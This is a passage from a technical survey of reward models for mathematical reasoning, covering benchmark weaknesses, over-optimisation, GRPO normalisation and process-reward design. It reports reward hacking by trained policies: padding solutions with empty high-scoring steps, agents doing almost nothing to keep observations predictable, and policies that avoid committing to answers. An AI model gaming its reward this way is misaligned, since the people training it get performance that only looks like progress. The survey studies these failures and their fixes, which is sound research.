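*ProcessBench* also shows that a right final answer, a widely used sign of sound reasoning, becomes less reliable as problems get harder. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a flawed step on GSM8K's school exercises, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Math-Shepherd's completion-based labels rely on this sign, and Zheng and colleagues add that such labels may be poorly suited to other models' solutions.

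Later process reward models do much better. In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored about three times as high on olympiad problems as the Skywork model did here. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a Qwen2.5-Math process reward model again had the best overall result on ProcessBench, which the paper attributes to extra large-scale step supervision. A model that learned from pseudo-labels scored very low. Much of the weakness that Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 therefore seems to come from the training data, which developers can improve.

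A judge's own skill at solving problems also matters. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight open models from two families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on MATH and their accuracy as judges on the RewardMATH benchmark. The sample is small, and a generally stronger model would probably do better at both tasks, but the result fits the idea that judges have trouble checking solutions to problems they can't solve themselves.

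### Familiar problems with different-looking solutions

A reward model can also fail on familiar problems if the solutions come from a different source than the ones it was trained on. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one generated by GPT-4. The correct solutions are consistently shorter because people skip steps, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes. A reward model could therefore score well on these pairs by preferring the shorter solution.

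*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to remove this cue. Each of its 483 problems has one right solution, which GPT-4 rewrote in a machine-like style, and nine wrong ones from various models. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the right solution above all nine. According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench had passed 95%, but most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

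The stricter scoring explains part of that drop. A model that wins 95% of single comparisons would win all nine independent comparisons only 63% of the time, and a score of 30% could come from a model that wins 87% of single comparisons. These figures are only a rough guide, because errors on the same problem are unlikely to be independent.

On their project page, Kim and colleagues report that Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the top models on RewardBench, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Stricter scoring alone should lower every model's score without reversing the rankings so sharply. Apart from the GPT-4 family, most of the language models they tried as judges scored close to zero, often because they gave all ten solutions the same rating. RewardMATH may still contain its own stylistic cue, since GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution but the incorrect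 ones come from many models.

Newer tests change the solution directly. *Reward Under Attack* examined two Skywork process reward models and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. According to its lay summary, rewording a correct solution barely changed its score, as it should, but the models often missed reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

### Reward models outside their own subject

Developers often use general reward models to score mathematics. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested several on GSM8K by comparing their scores for generated solutions with their scores for the reference solution. The original Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest error rate, scoring wrong solutions above the reference in more than 12% of cases, though its next version did much better. GSM8K is the easiest of the sets above, so these errors occurred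 even on relatively easy problems.

An early experiment suggested that written judgements transfer better than plain scores. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs about general instructions. They tested the results on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and, for unfamiliar data, on RewardBench. Their generative reward models matched Bradley-Terry models on the familiar data and beat them by 10% to 45% on the unfamiliar tasks.

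Most of that advantage may have come from the language model itself. With written reasoning and a majority vote, the same model scored 67.8% on UltraFeedback and 75.2% on RewardBench before any reward training. Training raised its score on UltraFeedback, the familiar data, to 73.9%, but on unfamiliar data it beat untrained judges by only 2% to 6%. Each generative score also used 32 sampled judgements, which takes far more computation than producing one scalar score. The near-zero results on RewardMATH show that writing out a judgement doesn't make a language model a reliable judge, and that RewardBench is an easy test of transfer in mathematics.

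A reward model's accuracy in one subject is also a poor guide to its usefulness in another. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models with different shares of their labels flipped and used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. They measured what share of the attainable gain in true reward a policy achieved. For best-of-N selection on mathematics, this share correlated at 0.61 with the reward model's accuracy on mathematics, but only at 0.24 to 0.34 with its accuracy on chat, code or safety. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was only 0.15 even for accuracy on mathematics.

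### When the policy's answers change

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how new answers to familiar questions affect a reward model's accuracy. They used general preference data and treated a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward. A reward model trained only on answers from the UltraFeedback dataset ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs that the policy had written, where guessing would give 50%.

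The policy's own answers may be harder to tell apart because they tend to be similar. A reward model trained only on pairs of these answers still ranked just 66.0% of such pairs correctly. This suggests that unfamiliar answers account for about 7 points of the 17.5-point drop, and that harder comparisons probably account for the rest. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

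A policy can also produce unfamiliar answers without any training if a developer draws enough samples. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies this at inference time by comparing best-of-N selection, in which a reward model chooses among answers from a fixed policy, with a majority vote over the same answers. On MATH-500, with ten samples per question, best-of-N selection gained less than 5 points over the vote for most policies. For Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than the vote with all four reward models.

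They then sorted the questions into five levels by how often the policy solved them and drew 32 samples per question. The reward model did worse than the vote on easy questions and better on hard ones. This pattern could arise without any effect of unfamiliarity. Suppose the scorer again accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a vote over 32 samples is almost never wrong, while a random choice among accepted answers is wrong about 1% of the time. If the policy is right 5% of the time, the vote nearly always fails, but choosing among accepted answers succeeds 32% of the time.

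Rare answers provide more direct evidence about unfamiliarity. For each question, Li and colleagues took the wrong response with the highest reward score and counted how often its final answer appeared among the samples. For most questions the count was below five, and common wrong answers rarely got the top score. As the number of samples grew, the reward model more often replaced a right choice with a wrong one. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, steadily lowered best-of-N accuracy, while majority-vote accuracy held up until temperatures above 0.9. In tree search, where the system explores several continuations of each partial solution, exploring five branches per step worked better than exploring more.

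Li and colleagues conclude that rare responses lie outside the reward model's training data. This is plausible, but a response can be rare for one policy and still be familiar to a reward model trained on responses from several policies. Counts will also be low wherever the policy makes few mistakes, such as on easy questions.

One proposed remedy, CRISP, adds up the reward scores of all responses with the same final answer, so that a single high score for a rare answer counts for less. It also starts new attempts from the opening steps of good earlier ones. With a process reward model, CRISP raised accuracy on MATH from 61% under plain best-of-N to 76% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 62% to 67% for Llama-3.1-8B. Weighted best-of-N, which usually means summing the scores by answer without the new attempts, reached only 60% and 62%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how CRISP generates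 solutions, and less from how it handles rare answers.

### Why low average error is not enough

A reward model can have a very low error rate on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that, on some question, the starting policy gives a right answer 60% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 39% of the time, and an unusual wrong answer, which cites an invented theorem, 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0. If a tester draws one right and one wrong answer from this policy, the reward model ranks them correctly 97.5% of the time. But a policy that maximises only this score will always give the wrong answer that cites the invented theorem.

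The KL penalty softens this result. If training fully maximises the objective given earlier, with penalty strength $\beta$, the new policy is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Putting the three kinds of answer into this formula gives:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Right answers | Invented-theorem answers |
|---|---|---|
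| Before training | 60% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.04 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The reward model is the same in every row. The failure occurs when the training distribution contains few of the answers that the model overrates and the optimisation is strong enough to make those answers common. With a moderate penalty, the same flawed model works well for training.

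Limiting how far the policy moves also limits how often it gives misjudged answers. If no answer becomes more than $C$ times as likely as before, and the reward model misjudges a share $\varepsilon$ of the starting policy's answers, then the new policy's share of misjudged answers is at most $C\varepsilon$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so a fivefold limit keeps the share at or below 5%. The guarantee is weaker when the policy has more to learn. To go from solving a problem 5% of the time to 90%, the policy must make some right answers at least 18 times as likely, and a limit loose enough to permit this also lets the share of misjudged answers reach 18%.

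Regret is the gap between a policy's true reward and the best attainable reward. Wen and colleagues adapt their definition from earlier work on general decision problems, including a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which concerns choosing among sampled answers, proves a lower bound on regret. For any alignment algorithm, there is a true reward and a reward model with a given average error for which the algorithm falls short of some better policy. The shortfall depends on that error and on coverage, which measures how likely the starting policy is to produce the better policy's answers. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real reward models fail this way. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a selection rule that favours high scores but stays close to the starting policy,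 because unlikely outputs are more open to reward hacking.

### Tasks the policy meets after training

A policy's failure on new tasks does not by itself show that a learned reward model was at fault. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained with existing methods, which mostly reward right final answers, often did well on familiar benchmarks but failed when a question was rephrased, made harder or padded with distracting details. One shortcut they describe is applying a fixed formula when the word "average" appears. An answer-matching program, which is not a learned reward model, rewards that shortcut whenever the formula gives the right answer.

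Wang and colleagues also had independent annotators judge the steps of solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and compared their judgements with the rewards. The rewards from answer checking and from two process reward models both tracked the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Lucky guesses scored about as well as fully sound solutions, while sound reasoning with a wrong final answer scored little better than reasoning that was wrong throughout. Answer checking ignores the steps by definition, but a process reward model is supposed to tell these cases apart. Training on learned step scores may therefore encourage the same shortcuts as training on answer checks, and introduce other biases as well.

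To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train two copies of one policy on the same questions with the same algorithm, one with a learned reward and the other with a rule-based one, and then test both on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Cai and colleagues come closest by comparing a rule-based checker with a language-model judge, but their scores are averages over several mathematics benchmarks, so they do not separate poor learning from poor transfer. The comparison in *DeepSeekMath* changed both the reward and how training used the scores. Neither experiment isolates the reward model's bias as the cause of failure on new tasks.

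A test for the bias towards tidy answers could compare performance on school exercises with whole-number answers and equally hard ones with fractional answers. If only the policy trained on the learned reward did worse on the fractional ones, the bias would be the likely cause.

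## Why optimising against a reward model magnifies its errors

A reward model's average error describes a typical answer, but training and best-of-N selection favour the answers it scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated answers are more common among the top scorers than among all answers. The invented theorem in the last section is an extreme case, but ordinary random error causes a milder version of the same effect.

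### How selection picks out errors

Write the proxy reward $U$ as an answer's true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose an answer's true value $V$ and the reward model's error $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is then right on average. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 3.5 on average, and only half of that is true value, with the rest being error.

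Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true value of an answer that scores $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise the true share of the score from 50% to 80%. The shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

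Random error of this kind makes progress look greater than it is, but doesn't reverse it. Choosing from 10, 100 and 1,000 answers gives average true values of 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3, and the overestimate grows by the same amounts. If the true reward falls while the proxy reward rises, the two most likely causes are a heavy-tailed error and an error that depends on the true value.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

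Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. Formally, $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty cannot guarantee good results when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

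Their proof uses a policy that imitates the reference policy but gives answers with an error above some threshold more often, for example with a probability of 1 divided by the threshold. The table shows how far such a policy is from the reference, first for a normal error and then for a heavy-tailed one whose chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$. Every policy in the table gains between 1 and 1.5 in average proxy reward.

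| Error threshold | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, normal error | KL divergence, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.013 |

If the error is normally distributed, huge errors are so rare that a policy must move very far from the reference to produce them even occasionally. With the heavy-tailed error, the required distance shrinks towards zero. The policy in the table's last row behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time and gets its extra reward from the remaining answers, which the reward model wildly overrates. If the share of such answers falls slightly more slowly than in the table, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true value stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They add that training may well not find these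 policies, since they prove only that such policies exist.

More encouragingly, they also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

Answers to reasoning problems are usually just right or wrong, so let $V$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy is right with probability $p$, the formula for the optimal policy in the last section gives these odds of a right answer:

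$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{1/\beta}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta} \mid \text{right}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta} \mid \text{wrong}]}$$

If the error is independent of correctness, the last fraction is 1, and a weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$) always makes right answers more likely. The invented theorem violates this condition because the largest positive error is on a wrong answer. At $\beta = 0.02$, the last fraction outweighs the other two factors, and only 29% of answers are right.

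The scores in that example all lie between 0 and 1, so the error has no heavy tail. Bounded scores prevent catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues point out, but they don't prevent the failure in the example. So the main concern with a reward model that outputs probabilities is whether its largest errors fall on wrong answers.

It can also be hard to notice that the error depends on the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre answers have any error. Nearly all the highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the reward model happened to overrate, and beyond a point, selecting more strictly stops improving the true value.

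To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model, yet gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

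These tests suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem, but the tests measured the distribution of scores, not of errors. Both models also judge general chat, and a search over token sequences can miss rare extreme scores.

### An experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward at many points in training, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier work on training language models to follow instructions. They used the gold model's choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

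The gold score first rose and then fell, both for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues describe the two curves with simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how soon the curve bends down. Each method has its own fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

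For best-of-$n$ selection, the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the number of samples determines $d$. The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Samples $n$ | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at about 147 samples and disappears at $d = 4$. Anything from about 25 to 1,400 samples gives at least 94% of the peak gain, so mild over-optimisation reduces the gain only slightly and is easy to miss.

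The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gradually after its peak than the curve for best-of-$n$ selection. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = 2.7$ and the gain reaches zero at $d = 7.4$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then checked it with up to 60,000, so they tested it as a prediction rather than only fitting it to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, a known flaw, so it probably doesn't hold at the very start of training.

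### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, whereas four times as much new data raised it substantially.

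Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. The experiment compared only these two sizes, which are small by 2026 standards.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. Its only effect on the gold score was to make the policy stop earlier along the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

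KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ selection for a similar improvement, because each update starts from the already altered policy. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls, because it would only have slowed the score's rise. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to unfamiliar answers, for which features that once indicated quality no longer do. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true value, so that answers the proxy overrates tend to be bad. The two explanations are compatible. For instance, a proxy that rewards length might be right about answers of ordinary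 length and overrate only the very long ones, which are also worse.

The result may not fully apply elsewhere, because the gold model has the same basic design as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. If it does, the gold score would fall later than human approval. The tasks were also general instructions, with no separate test of reasoning.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

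Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Its loss comes from rearranging the formula for the optimal policy, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each question. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

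where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty, and the constant cancels out.

DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use no separate reward model that a policy could exploit, so one might hope that they avoid over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested all three on summarising Reddit posts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained policies of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, with each size at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

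As the KL divergence grew, performance rose and then fell for all three methods. Policies with weak penalties often peaked after seeing only 25% of the data. The smallest policy got worse soonest, while the largest IPO policy showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results about as well as a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, so the experiment doesn't show which formula is right.

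Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preference data that leaves too much undetermined. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contains only two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes these two answers equally likely relative to the reference. The loss is the same whether each has a probability of 50% or almost zero, so the policy can put nearly all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

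Penalising length didn't remove the decline either. The policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs also predicted its win rate poorly, so a trainer could not find the peak from training statistics alone.

### Over-optimisation in reasoning

The clearest early evidence from mathematics is Cobbe and colleagues' finding that performance declined beyond 400 samples. They also reduced the verifier's influence by letting its highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 samples, voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 solutions, and with 3,200 samples, among about the top 30. An overrated solution that ranks first is unlikely to win the vote unless others share its answer.

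*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH plateaued at around 100 samples rather than falling, whether a majority vote, a reward model or a combination of the two chose the answer. This happened even though the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples eventually passed 95%. The reward model's errors can't be the whole explanation, because the majority vote plateaued too, and both methods have trouble picking out rare right answers.

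Searching longer also makes an accepted answer less trustworthy. When a problem needs many attempts, few of them are right, so false positives make up more of what the verifier accepts, as in the last section's comparison of easier and harder problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which concerns training on accepted mathematics solutions, reports that the false positive rate among accepted answers, as judged by human experts, rose with the number of attempts a problem needed. Language-model judges underestimated this rate.

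The true reward can also start falling early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The policy had learned to avoid committing to an answer, and accuracy dropped on all 16 tasks. The size of the fall is uncertain with so few questions, but its direction was consistent across three checkpoints.

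The reported KL divergence in that run was only 0.007 at step 45, far below the values at which Gao and colleagues' policies peaked. The figures may not be directly comparable, because training logs often average KL over tokens while Gao and colleagues measured it over whole answers. Even so, a low KL reading is not evidence that the policy is safe from over-optimisation.

### How GRPO turns small differences into large updates

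The first section noted that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn tiny score differences into large advantages. A comparison with right/wrong rewards shows how large. Suppose a policy gives four wrong answers, and a reward model scores them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.105 and their standard deviation is 0.00866, so the last answer's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_4 = \frac{0.12 - 0.105}{0.00866} = 1.73$$

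Now suppose a program checks four answers to another question and gives them 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the one correct answer also gets an advantage of 1.73. The update rewarding this correct answer is only as strong as the one rewarding a wrong answer for a trivially higher score.

This happens because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. The first set of scores is the second set multiplied by 0.02, plus 0.10. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.015 and 0.75, so the correct answer would count 50 times as much.

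Small differences in reward are most dangerous when they follow a pattern. Suppose the reward model scores answers 0.02 points higher when they contain a certain phrase. Whenever the answers are otherwise equal, the phrase alone determines which answer the update makes more likely, and the update is still full-sized. A bias that looks negligible compared with the score difference between right and wrong answers can therefore have a large effect on training.

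Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with right/wrong rewards, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training. With a learned reward model, most of these groups would produce full-sized updates instead of none.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls the effect an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it. The most controlled evidence comes from Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), although its reward came from a fixed rule rather than a learned model. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task and up to about 0.1 for getting better at predicting what they would observe next.

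When every attempt in a group failed, the tiny prediction reward could become the main difference between them. The agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks, presumably because predictable situations are easy to reach by doing very little. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth did not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the reduction. Removing only this division restored the success rate to that of agents trained without the prediction reward. Leaving out groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly.

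Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also dropped the division for learned rewards in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, because dividing amplifies noise in continuous rewards. Rewards unrelated to correctness can create the same risk. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites work in which a graded length penalty on wrong answers made GRPO training collapse.

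### DeepSeek-R1 and when to stop

DeepSeek ran into the problem at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for the company's reasoning model. In the second, fixed rules scored answers in mathematics, code and logic, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety on general questions.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs, none of them about reasoning problems. It took several precautions against bias. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also matched the overall lengths of chosen and rejected answers closely. During training, the reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

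Even so, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, shows a run of roughly 700 steps in which the helpfulness reward rose while the policy's single-attempt success rate on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces fell. The plotted rates lie between about 28% and 36%, so the fall was at most around 8 percentage points.

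The graph shows that a learned reward can rise while a very large model's reasoning gets worse. It is weaker evidence about whether training over-optimised helpfulness itself, because DeepSeek compared the reward with programming ability, not with people's opinions of the answers. The answers may have become more helpful while the policy lost some of its skill at programming. A comparison run without the helpfulness reward would have helped to distinguish this from over-optimisation. DeepSeek still considered the risk serious enough to keep learned reward models out of the training for reasoning.

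The KL penalty did little to limit how far the policy moved overall in this system. In the first stage, DeepSeek set the penalty's strength to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty measured distance only from a policy that had already changed. DeepSeek kept most of these settings for the second stage.

Limiting the number of training steps is a form of early stopping, which means ending training before the true reward has fallen far. The usual procedure is to save copies of the policy during training, test each one with a measure that the reward model does not influence, and keep the best. For mathematics, that measure can be accuracy on held-out problems with known answers.

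The tests need to be frequent, since the legal reasoning policy lost a third of its accuracy within 30 steps. They also need to cover the abilities the developer cares about, because a test of helpfulness alone could have missed the fall in programming performance. A single stopping point is also a compromise. The comparison with majority voting in the last section showed that reward-model selection can already do harm on easy questions while it still helps on hard ones, and the same may be true of training.

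Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place and gives up any further improvement a better reward model would have allowed. Gao and colleagues estimate the improvement from one alternative, which is to divide training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If the fitted coefficients stayed the same throughout, the true reward would rise by an extra $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, training one new reward model halfway to the old peak would raise the gain at that peak from 1.36 to 2.30. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, because otherwise ever more frequent retraining would bring unlimited gains.

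## Reward models that score each step

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Unlike early stopping, they could give the policy better information about its mistakes, because the scores indicate where a solution went wrong. But they also give the policy more scores to exploit, and several early attempts to train with them had poor results.

### Credit for individual steps

Credit assignment means working out how much each decision contributed to a result. An outcome reward does little to solve this problem. When a solution fails, training makes its sound steps less likely along with the mistake, as with solution D's correct algebra in the fraction problem. Sound steps also appear in successful solutions, so they recover over many attempts, but longer solutions need more attempts before the difference between sound steps and mistakes shows. *ConsensusBench* (2026) describes credit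 assignment under outcome rewards as essentially unsolved for long chains of reasoning.

Answer matching gives individual steps some credit whenever several answers in a group begin with the same words, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves. Suppose half of a group of eight equally long answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If four of the eight share an opening line and three of those are right, the line gets +1 three times and −1 once, for a total of +2. The shared line's success rate thus works like a Monte Carlo step label. But sampled solutions soon diverge, so later steps get little of this credit. A reliable process reward model would give every step its own credit, even when all the attempts fail.

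### Why adding up the scores rewards padding

The usual objective for step scores is the one that researchers use for games and robots, where an agent collects rewards as it acts and tries to maximise the total. Pan and colleagues write it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\Big]$$

where $R_k$ is the score of step $k$ and $K$ is the number of steps. The policy itself determines $K$. Five useful steps that score 0.9 each earn 4.5, while twenty empty steps that score 0.9 each earn 18. An empty step might restate the question or repeat an earlier line. If the reward model's job is to check whether steps are correct, it is right to score such a step highly, so padding can pay even when the reward model makes no mistakes.

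An early experiment showed how badly training can go when a reward model's scores are added to the reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with known answers. Every run used a rule-based reward for right answers, and some runs added scores from an outcome or process reward model. All runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. This project is separate from the scaling-law work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

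The outcome reward model made almost no difference to accuracy on MATH, which was 30.57% with it and 30.58% without it. This is probably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures exactly. Training with the process reward model reduced accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, far below the untrained model's 24.90%.

In one sample, the problem was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The policy wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without carrying them out, and these scored above 0.9. Later steps shrank to single words and even an emoji. The reward model gave these low scores of 0.12 to 0.20, but the solution's total still reached 146. When the policy's reward is the sum of the step scores, adding any step with a positive score increases it.

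The reward for a right answer was too small to offset the points given for empty steps. A right answer was worth 5 points in these runs, so five useful steps with a right answer would score 9.5, about half of what twenty empty steps would score with a wrong answer.

Two common remedies for overlong answers also fell short when the researchers padded a correct solution. With a penalty for each step, a solution padded with nonsense steps could still score higher than the original. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps prevented that, but favoured a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough, presumably because that sentence scored above the solution's average.

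### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two rules that limit how much a solution can earn from its step scores. Write $s_k$ for the process reward model's score for step $k$. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.05 gets -0.75. Extra steps therefore can't raise the total reward, and any that score below 0.8 lower it.

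Delta pays a step the difference between its own score and the next step's score:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Adding these rewards from step $k$ onwards cancels everything except $s_k$:

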